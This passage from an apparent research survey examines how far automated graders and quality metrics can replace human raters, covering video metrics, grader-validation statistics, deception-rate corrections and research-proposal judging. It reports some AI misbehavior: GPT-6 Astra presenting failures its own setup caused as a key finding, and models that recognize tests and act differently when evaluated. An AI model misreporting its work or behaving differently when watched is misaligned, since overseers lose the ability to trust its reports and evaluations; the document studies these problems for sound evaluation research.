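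A few false positives would distort a rate this low, as they would with rare deception. If a grader had wrongly approved 5% of the failed projects and made no other errors, the measured rate would have been 7.4% instead of the original 2.5%.

### Research proposals: TASTE

Research proposals are harder to judge than finished work, because nobody knows what the research will find. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

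Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement with the other pair was 59% before the discussions and 68% after. Among those confident judgments, agreement reached 83% when the two scores also differed by at least 2 points, although this is based on only 19 comparisons.

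Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 21%, they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently, and in 23% they had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalize. Discussion can correct a misreading and a rubric can set the weights, but neither can settle what an experiment will show before it is run.

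The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least 2 points apart. To estimate how often another expert would agree, Baig and colleagues randomly chose, for each proposal, a score from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time. A more usual comparison, using only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

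The best of 19 models, Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Noise in the labels cannot explain a score this low. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two researchers are equally likely to pick it, with independent errors. If they agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. A perfect judge would then match about 87% of the labels.

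Even the 60% may be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score at least that much about half the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately, which suggests some real ability.

Fable 5 did worse on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It matched 69% of the labels on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it matched only about 4 of these 18. Both people and models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often did so anyway. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

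Most models did better with the researchers' scoring guide than without it. Adding examples of past judgments helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that this was because many relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, that would not help with an unfamiliar proposal.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents, but they scored near chance here. The lowest score was about 41%, which is compatible with guessing because there were only 92 pairs.

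### Research and design at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Its staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's criteria on average.

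Hong and colleagues consider a score of 65% a failure, because a manager would reject or send back work of that quality. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. Models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, without checking whether the setup had caused them. A grader that only checked whether the report stated a clear finding would have given it credit. To catch the error, a grader must check whether the setup could have produced the finding.

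Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so leading that index did not mean a model could do this work to an employee's standard.

If a model, rather than Epoch's staff, graded such work, self-preference could distort decisions about automating a job. A manager who let the model choose between its own draft and an employee's could end up with the worse draft, and the model's choice would make the automation look successful.

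Hand grading led Epoch's staff to leave part of their basic chart-making to AI. Epoch also dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

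## Statistical tests for replacing or reducing human ratings

To decide whether a grader can replace experts, someone has to measure how often it agrees with them and decide how much agreement is enough. Pinson (2025), in *New Statistical Methods*, reports that this second question comes up in every ITU discussion about standardizing a metric, and that engineers usually settle it by comparing the metric with PSNR. But a metric can beat PSNR and still be much worse than people. Newer statistical methods compare a metric with people directly, while other methods keep a small human panel and use the metric to reduce the number of ratings needed.

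### How many viewers a metric is worth

Margaret Pinson, an engineer at NTIA, used the disagreement between human panels as the standard for judging metrics. Two laboratories that show the same clips to different viewers will sometimes reach different conclusions, and nobody can expect a metric to do better.

Pinson (2023), in *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*, examined 88 cases where two panels had rated the same material. For each pair of clips, Pinson used a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, to decide whether each panel found the first clip better than, worse than or indistinguishable from the second. Apart from one outlier, the two panels ranked clips in opposite orders in about 0.15% of pairs on average. Pinson recommends investigating any rate above 0.31%, and takes a rate above 1% to mean that the two tests differed in their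 methods, surroundings or viewers.

Panels disagree much more often about whether two clips differ in quality at all. *Confidence Intervals for Subjective Tests and Objective Metrics* (Pinson, 2020) reports 66 comparisons between panels that covered a wide range of quality. Both panels found the same clip better in 63% of clip pairs, neither found a difference in 17%, and only one found a difference in 19%. This baseline rests on less varied data than the number of comparisons suggests, because 45 of the 66 come from one experiment in which ten panels rated the same 60 clips.

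Pinson then used data from VQEG's first television trial to estimate how often a small group of viewers would give misleading results. A simulation drew one to twelve viewers from one laboratory and compared their average ratings with the judgments of 24 viewers from the other laboratories.

| Viewers in the group | Clip pairs ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% |
| 2 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
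| 6 | 4.4% |
| 9 | 3.5% |
| 12 | 3.0% |

These are averages, and the rate for one viewer ranged from 3% to 30%.

The same count for a metric shows how many viewers it is equivalent to. Pinson treated any difference in the metric's scores as ranking one clip above the other, but counted a difference in the panel's ratings only if it exceeded 0.5 points on the five-point scale, about the smallest difference that a good panel of 24 can reliably detect. In VQEG's trial of video for small screens and computers, PSNR ranked 11% of clip pairs in the wrong order, which made it equivalent to one viewer. Two other metrics did worse than one viewer, ranking 19% and 22% of pairs in the wrong order.

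| Metric | Information it uses | Equivalent number of viewers |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Original and processed picture | 1 |
| Best metrics in VQEG trials ending in 2008 and 2010 | Original and processed picture | 3 |
| OPTICOM BSM0 | Codec, bitrate, resolution and frame rate | 3 |
| Yonsei BSM0 | Codec, bitrate, resolution and frame rate | 6 |
| OPTICOM BSM1 | The same, plus the type and size of each frame | 9 |
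| P.1204.5 | Codec, bitrate, resolution, frame rate and received picture | 9 |

Yonsei's metric does not use the picture. It can match six viewers only where settings such as the bitrate largely determine the quality, and it would not detect a badly focused camera. The figures for the last four metrics are also less independent than those from VQEG's blind trials, because OPTICOM and Yonsei ran the analyses themselves and Yonsei used only its own databases. The metrics were tested on different clips, so the table does not show which is best, and Pinson warns against using the method for that purpose.

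A metric's errors also have a different pattern from viewers' errors. When two panels rate the same clips, the differences between their averages look like random noise. A metric's errors cluster, because it repeatedly scores certain kinds of distortion wrongly. For a broadcaster whose programs contain such a distortion, a "nine-viewer" metric would be less accurate than nine viewers.

As in the ITU's method, users can ignore small differences in a metric's scores. Pinson sets the threshold so that false rankings and false differentiations together make up no more than 16.5% of clip pairs, a limit based on the largest disagreements seen between laboratories. A metric used with this threshold counts as equivalent to a panel if

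√(share of pairs that both rank the same way) + 1.2 × (share that both call a tie) ≥ 0.91.

The formula accounts for ties being more common when clips are similar in quality. Pairs of laboratories scored between 0.91 and 1.05. The best metric in the small-screen trial ranked 59% of pairs as the panel did and agreed on ties in 13%, which gave it a score of about 0.92, so it passed. PSNR, with 48% and 15%, scored 0.87 and failed.

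This definition of equivalence is lenient because its limits come from the worst agreement between laboratories rather than typical agreement. The best metric passed even though it reversed the panel's ranking in about 2% of pairs, more than ten times the average rate between laboratories.

When no metric has been validated over a suitable range, a few people may be a better substitute for a full panel than a metric would be. In *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)*, Pérez, Janowski and colleagues had people rate the same clips up to ten times. They found that three or four team members who each rate the clips several times produce results comparable to those of a good metric. People also notice obvious faults in a new technology that a metric built for older technologies can miss.

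### The Alternative Annotator Test

Pinson's method suits ratings of picture and sound. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test with a yes-or-no result for labels of any kind. It needs at least three people who have labeled the same 50 to 100 items.

The test sets aside each person in turn and compares that person's labels, and the grader's, with the labels of everyone else. It then calculates two shares:

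- the share of items on which the grader is at least as close to the others as the person is
- the share on which the person is at least as close as the grader.

Ties count toward both the grader's share and the person's. The grader wins against this person if its share is significantly greater than the person's share minus a discount, ε, which reflects the lower cost of automatic labels. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

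Suppose the grader is at least as close on 80% of items and the person on 85%, and ε is 0.2. The two tie on 65% of items, the grader is closer on 15%, and the person is closer on 20%. With 100 items, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the grader wins although it did slightly worse than the person. With 50 items, the p-value is about 0.04. That would not be low enough if the results for the other people were similar, because the procedure corrects for testing several people at once.

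Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed. But with up to 24 attempts per dataset, some combinations may have passed by luck. A developer who chooses a grader this way should repeat the test on new items.

### AltRA-Test: replacing one label per item

In large projects, different people often label different items, and many datasets do not record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, adapted the method to such data. Their version is a non-inferiority test of whether the labels stay about as consistent when a grader replaces one person per item. It works as follows:

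1. The software draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, that is as large as the original set.
2. For each item drawn, it picks three human labels at random.
3. It makes a copy of each set of three labels and replaces one human label with the grader's.
4. It calculates agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) for the all-human labels and for the mixed labels, and subtracts the first from the second.
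5. It adds a margin, which is the loss of agreement that the researchers are willing to accept.
6. It repeats all this, 300 times in the published experiments. The grader passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = c × (3 ÷ labels per item) × (1 − human agreement).

The constant c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that researchers will accept. Omar and colleagues recommend 0.1. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin with three labels per item is 0.04. With six labels, the margin is 0.02, because replacing one label in six has about half the effect of replacing one in three.

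With a margin of 0.04, the grader's agreement with a person can be about 0.06 lower than the agreement between two people, or 0.54 instead of 0.60. This is because the margin applies to the average over all three pairs of labels, and replacing one person's label with the grader's changes only two of those pairs.

A grader this close to the limit would usually fail, because the test also allows for chance. Suppose the mixed labels have an average agreement of 0.59, which gives an average result of 0.03 after the margin is added. If the standard deviation between repetitions is 0.01, nearly all results are above zero and the grader passes. If it is 0.03, about one in six results is below zero and the grader fails. Using more items reduces this variation.

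Omar and colleagues chose c by simulating people and graders with known accuracy. With c at 0.1, graders more accurate than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Graders less accurate than people passed less than 5% of the time on average. The older Alternative Annotator Test approved fewer of the better graders at the same rate of wrong approvals.

The researchers then tested 18 models as graders on 20 real datasets of text, images, sound and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, graders passed in 71 of 201 grader-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The 47% figure probably somewhat overestimates how often graders would pass on new data, because each grader had several chances to pass.

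The dataset mattered more than the choice of model or prompt. Every grader passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed almost perfectly on it (0.90). The best mixed labels reached only 0.61 there. High human agreement therefore shows that a task is well defined, but a model may still be unable to do it.

One dataset, of small photographs, also had trusted labels, so the researchers could check the test's decisions. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

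About 100 items were often enough. Among graders that passed with 300 items, the average number needed was 115, and it ranged from 70 to 225 depending on the model. These figures exclude graders that failed with 300 items, so a developer whose grader fails with 100 cannot be sure whether the grader is inadequate or the sample is too small.

### What a pass does not establish

Both tests compare the grader with a typical panel member, not with the panel's average, which is more reliable. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the average of three people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.82, by the same formula as for the law students' scores. A grader that passes could replace one of the three people, but a developer who replaced the whole panel with it might get scores only about as reliable as one person's.

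The standard also depends on who is on the panel. In the English-to-Russian study by Popov and colleagues, WMT annotators missed most errors that experts marked. A grader could match such annotators and miss the same errors. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect mistakes that graders and people share.

Passing the test means little when human raters hardly agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, even a grader that labeled at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only if agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets fell below this threshold, including one of preferences between synthetic voices, where agreement was 0.01.

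A grader can also match the majority of raters while misrepresenting a smaller group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the test when the researchers used labels from all raters. When they repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three models failed in the Latinx group.

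### How automatic checking made a benchmark easier

Automated judgments can agree closely with human ones and still contain errors that change a study's conclusions. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studies grammar benchmarks in which each item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. Only one of the two is supposed to be acceptable, and a language model gets the item right if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Because native speakers sometimes disagree with the intended answer, benchmark builders have people check the items.

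Tang and Qu used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna as checkers instead. The table shows the results on 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people. An answer counts as unsupported if at most half of the people chose it.

| Checker | Agreement with the majority of other people | Unsupported answers found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
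| Models choosing the better sentence | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% |
| Models rating each sentence separately | 81.2% to 90.1% | 38% to 52% |

When the models chose between the sentences, they agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but found far fewer of the unsupported answers. Because about 95% of the intended answers were fine, these models could pass a test based on overall agreement and still do the job badly.

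The English result is imprecise because only 19 answers were unsupported. One person also raised many false alarms, since only 16% of their objections were to unsupported answers. The models did better on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where they found 38% to 46% of the unsupported answers when choosing between sentences. One person found 50%.

The evidence that the models' errors were biased is stronger. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller language models on the pairs. Among pairs that people supported, these models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those that Gemini had flagged, using separate ratings, than on those it had accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs in effect removed valid questions that language models find hard. It raised the average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference.

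Human objections also identified difficult pairs, but the gap for one person was smaller, at 13.7 points. Tang and Qu repeated the test with Dutch sentences, fixing the whole procedure in advance, and again found a gap, of 13.4 points with the Gemini filter.

The ranking of the ten models barely changed, with at most two of the 45 pairs switching places. The automatic checker would therefore have worked almost as well for identifying the best model, but it made the models look closer to mastering grammar than they were.

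### Combining many automatic scores with a few human ones

Developers can keep some human ratings and use them to correct the grader. Suppose a developer wants to know the average score that people would give a chatbot's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader scores 10,000 answers and gives them an average of 0.72. People and the grader both score another 200 answers from the same source, and the human scores are 0.06 lower on average. For any set of answers,

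average human score = average grader score + average of (human score − grader score).

The developer can measure the first term cheaply on many answers and estimate the second from a few. The combined estimate is 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general method for averages and other statistics. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how good the grader is, but people have to score a random sample of the answers. If they score only the easy ones, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

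The uncertainty has two sources:

variance of the estimate = variance of grader scores ÷ 10,000 + variance of the differences ÷ 200.

Suppose human and grader scores both have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the differences is 0.064, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.018, compared with 0.028 using the 200 human scores alone. But if the correlation is only 0.4, the differences vary more than the human scores, and the standard error rises to 0.031, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader.

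*PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the grader a weight, w:

estimate = w × average grader score + average of (human score − w × grader score).

The first average comes from the 10,000 answers and the second from the 200. If w is 0, the grader has no influence, and if w is 1, the result is the original estimate. Any weight fixed in advance gives the right answer on average, so the developer can choose the one with the smallest variance. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the formula for the best weight. When there are far more automatic scores than human ones, it is approximately

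w = ρ × (standard deviation of human scores ÷ standard deviation of grader scores),

where ρ is the correlation between the two. The variance of the estimate is then about (1 − ρ²) times what it would be with the human scores alone, so each human score is worth 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) scores.

| Correlation (ρ) | Human scores saved (ρ²) | What 200 human scores are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 220 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 267 |
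| 0.7 | 49% | 392 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 556 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 |

Automated scores that correlate moderately with quality labels can replace only a small share of human ratings. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the quality labels, which would reduce the number of human scores needed by 22%.

For comparing two translation systems, the relevant correlation is between differences in scores. Gao and colleagues subtract one system's human score from the other's on each passage, do the same with the metric scores, and correlate the two sets of differences. A metric that ranks systems well only because its errors cancel out over many passages can have a low correlation at the passage level and save few human scores. A metric that correlates negatively with human scores can still save some, because the method gives it a negative weight.

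The correction applies only to the system that people scored. If a grader scores one chatbot 0.06 too high, it may score another 0.15 too high, so each needs its own human sample. Very small samples are also risky because the usual confidence intervals rely on an approximation that can fail. Gao and colleagues offer an alternative test for small samples, but it requires the score differences to be distributed symmetrically.

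### When the grader is no better than the system

Automated graders save the fewest human labels when the new system being evaluated is as good as the best available grader, which may be when developers most need the saving. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the system, no correction method can save more than half of the human labels.

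An example with yes-or-no questions shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the system and the grader each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader marks the system wrong wherever their answers differ. In the best case, they never get the same question wrong. The grader then marks the system wrong on 20 questions, the 10 the system got wrong and the 10 the grader got wrong.

Half of the grader's objections are therefore mistaken, even in this ideal case. The squared correlation between its marks and the correct marks is 0.44, so using it reduces the number of human labels needed by 44%. The reduction would be 49% if the grader and the model it grades were both 99% accurate. If both are 90% accurate but their errors are independent, they sometimes make the same mistake, and the reduction falls to 39%.

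A more accurate grader is much more useful. If it gets 97 questions right and shares no mistakes with the system, it marks the system wrong on 13 questions and is right about 10 of them. This saves 74% of the labels. A grader might reach this accuracy if it has a reference answer or can run the code it is grading. Without either, developers of the most capable systems may have no grader that is clearly better than the system they are testing.

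In experiments, Dorner and colleagues saved even fewer labels than the theory allows. Saving a third of the labels can still be worthwhile when each one takes an expert an hour, but experts have to provide the rest.

### Correcting a reported rate

For yes-or-no labels, developers can also correct the reported rate if they know the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The flags are a mix of real cases and false alarms, so

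flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. For the earlier example of deceptive transcripts (sensitivity 90%, specificity 95%, flagged rate 5.425%), the formula gives (0.05425 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0.5%, the true rate.

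METR's correction for maintainers' decisions used a specificity of 100%, which reduces the formula to the observed rate divided by the sensitivity, 0.68.

When the behavior is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the true specificity is 95% but the developer believes it is 95.5%, the corrected rate of deception is 1.1%, more than twice the true rate. If the developer believes it is 94.5%, the corrected rate is below zero.

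To measure the specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 7,300 honest transcripts. If they instead labeled that many random transcripts and counted the deceptive ones, they would know the deception rate to within about 0.16 percentage points, while the corrected rate would be uncertain by about 0.6 points. Prediction-powered estimation would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 7%, because the grader's labels have a correlation of 0.26 with the correct ones.

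The correction works much better when the behavior is common. If 30% of transcripts were deceptive, the same grader would flag 30.5%, and an error of half a percentage point in its specificity would change the corrected rate by only about 0.4 points.

Developers could avoid collecting new human labels by reusing a grader's error rates from an earlier model's answers, but this is risky because, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the accuracy of safety graders depended on which model had written the answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's error rates into the estimate, and an extended version lets them differ between kinds of output. The developer then needs evidence about the grader's errors on each kind.

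## What the cases share and where AI behavior differs from picture quality

All the tests and corrections above use human ratings as the standard. That was reasonable for television, because broadcasters wanted to know what viewers thought, but it is less obviously reasonable for medical advice or computer code, where raters can be mistaken. The table compares the nine cases.

| Case | What was scored | Human standard | Validated range | Reference | Systems tuned on the metric | What failed |
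|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | Compressed clips | Ordinary viewers' ratings | Digital compression without transmission errors | Original clip | None reported | Even the best metrics predicted ratings less well than a second panel would |
| Telephone speech | Calls, later recordings with noise removed | Listeners' ratings | Narrow-band telephone speech | Clean recording | Yes, noise-removal software | Systems trained on PESQ got high scores for unpleasant audio |
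| Streaming video | Compressed video | Viewers' ratings | Ordinary compression | Original video | Yes, encoders | Filters raised VMAF without improving the picture |
| Images | Compressed, restored and generated images | Choices between images, guesses whether an image is real | Mostly blur, noise and older compression | Original image, except for generated ones | Some, on pixel error | Metrics misjudged detail that neural networks had invented |
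| Translation | Translated passages | Crowd workers to professional translators | Languages and systems with earlier ratings | Professional translation or none | Yes | Tuned systems ranked too high, and metrics missed a wrong dialect |
| Chatbot answers | Answers to open questions | Votes of users or students | Chatbots that differ clearly in quality | Usually none | Yes | Length, style and order changed verdicts, and scores rose in training while quality fell |
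| Safety | Answers and transcripts | A few raters, sometimes one | Particular models and writing styles | None | None reported | Error rates changed with style and source model, and false alarms swamped rare behavior |
| Software | Code changes | Project maintainers | Behavior that the tests check | Tests written for the human fix | Yes, on similar tests | Maintainers rejected most AI changes that had passed |
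| Expert work | Medical, legal, office and research work | Physicians, law students, professionals, researchers | General medical criteria | Rubric or none | Yes, in experiments with rubrics | Rubrics missed important faults, and graders were close to guessing on research proposals |

Tuning caused the most predictable errors. When developers trained or selected systems on a metric, the metric tended to score those systems too high, and adding test items cannot remove that bias. Without tuning, metrics erred in both directions. Most image metrics overrated JPEG AI, while VMAF underrated a neural video encoder.

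Metrics also usually did best on the kind of material they had been tested on, but there were exceptions. PESQ worked fairly well on ordinary noise-removal software, which it hadn't been tested on, and British Telecom's metric did much worse on one of the two television formats the company had tested it on.

Automated metrics usually matched human judgment better when ranking systems than when judging single outputs. The rankings failed when the metric's errors affected some systems more than others, as when GPT-5 came second on software tests but tied for last in maintainers' judgments.

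A reference did not stop developers from exploiting PESQ and VMAF. In software, failing the tests was much better evidence than passing them.

The human standard comes from fewer people toward the bottom of the table, from 297 viewers in the first television trial to a single maintainer for pytest. Low agreement with that standard is therefore weaker evidence against the grader in the later cases.

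### Opinions and facts

Picture quality is measured by how a clip looks to viewers, so if most of them think it looks good, no other fact could prove them wrong. But people judging AI output can agree and still be mistaken. For example, three programmers can overlook the same security hole, and a panel of physicians can agree on the wrong dose.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well ratings reflect such errors. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, most written by language models, and another group marked ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

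In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but crowd workers marked more errors in them. Overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded, which doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The researchers' own labels were not a neutral standard, but the opposite error counts for cautious answers are hard to explain if the crowd workers were checking facts.

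Scoring graders by their agreement with human ratings penalizes a grader that catches errors people miss. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error and people notice 10 of them. A grader that finds all 20 agrees with the people on 90 answers, while one that misses the same 10 errors as the people agrees on all 100. A developer who chose the grader with the higher agreement would pick the worse one.

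One can object that people never shared a single opinion of picture quality. Standards experts saw differences that laboratory viewers missed. People who are asked which image is closer to the original will also favor different software from people who are asked which looks natural. Engineers therefore always had to decide whom to ask and what to ask them.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much the choice of human raters can matter for text. Three experts and five crowd workers rated the same 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A model grader's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the grader did. Increasing the grader's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters raised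 its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with the crowd near zero.

The crowd workers' averaged ratings had a reliability of about 0.83, which gives a noise ceiling of 0.91, so someone who had only those ratings would have blamed the grader for the low correlation. But the ratings depended partly on which news article a summary came from and not measurably on which system wrote it, so they could not help anyone compare systems, however consistent they were. It is unclear why the crowd differed from the experts, because the experts also had a second round in which they saw one another's scores.

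The objection is right that both fields depend on the choice of panel. But people can check a panel against the facts only when the question is factual rather than a matter of taste.

### How quickly the evidence ages

Human eyesight has not changed since 1997, so a study of which errors viewers notice can remain useful for decades. Evidence about AI systems becomes outdated faster. METR's comparison of software tests with maintainers' decisions appeared six months after the release of the newest model it covered.

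New models also have different faults from older ones. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give excessively discouraging or moralizing answers. A grader validated on the older model's sycophantic answers may not have been tested on discouraging or moralizing ones.

The history of image metrics weakens this contrast. Human vision stayed the same, but neural networks changed the kinds of errors viewers saw, so picture engineers faced the same problem, though it developed more slowly.

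Developers can also revalidate a grader for each new model, since Omar and colleagues' replacement test often needs only about 100 items. This works well for common kinds of output but not for rare deception, which requires far more labels.

### Systems that can recognize a test

VQEG hid its test clips from metric developers, but it had no reason to hide the trial from the video encoders, because an encoder applies the same rules to a clip whether or not anyone is testing it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some language models change their behavior when they detect a test. They may comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems at stake, so a test can make a model look worse as well as better.

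This has already affected published evaluations. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's output often included statements that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior in those scenarios to represent its behavior in real situations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason.

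However, recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which saying they were being tested had little effect on reasoning models' behavior. But a model might recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and ordinary ones produced distinguishable internal activity in all six models it examined.

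Some of this recognition may depend on superficial cues. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured detection as the probability that a random test prompt is ranked above a random ordinary one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. When the researchers separated prompt format from context, the best open model reached only 0.62, and two others that had scored above 0.64 fell to about 0.5. More realistic formats could therefore make tests harder to detect, at least for these models.

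A more basic objection is that test recognition has little bearing on whether a grader can replace people. If a model behaves well only because it has recognized the test, its transcripts will mislead a human panel too. Better agreement between graders and people cannot fix this, because the problem is in the behavior that developers collect.

### Graders that share the system's blind spots

A model grader and the chatbot it grades may have learned the same false claim from the same web pages. PSNR and a conventional encoder can't share this kind of error, because neither contains learned information about what a picture shows.

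*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, as Hossain and colleagues later found for graders.

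The researchers then used one model's answers to grade the others. These graders overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In an invented example that shows why, the grader answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks a system right whenever their answers match.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 76 |
| Only the system right | 5 | 14 |
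| Only the grader right | 25 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 6 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the grader, if 60% of joint errors match | 64 | 79.6 |

The weaker system gains 9 points for errors that match the grader's and loses 5 for correct answers where the grader was wrong. The stronger system gains only 3.6 points and loses 14 for the same reasons. The measured difference is therefore about 16 points, while the true difference is 30.

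*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias when language models graded written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine graders favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

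Much of the favoritism that model graders appear to show toward their own answers may be deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better, but that they are more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer when it is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applied its control for hard questions to four earlier studies, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Even without favoritism, a grader that lacks the same knowledge as the model it grades will pass errors it cannot recognize. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of this risk when a model grades clinical text from its own family.

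People also share errors, as the crowd workers did when they trusted assertive answers. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, compared with little more than two for the nine model graders. The human estimate is rough because Kohli treated the raters as interchangeable, but it suggests that people share errors to a lesser degree than model graders do.

Giving the grader information that the system lacked may help more than changing the grader. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what graders could see on seven benchmarks. What the graders could see mattered more than which of three graders was used, even though their prices differed at least tenfold. On two kinds of task, a system's revised answers were worse than its originals when the feedback came from a grader that had not seen the material the answers had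 to be consistent with.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

The noise ceiling assumes that votes scatter around one true value. That is workable for the sharpness of a picture, but the question of whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may have two reasonable answers. When a rater has to choose one, the vote doesn't show that the other may also be reasonable.

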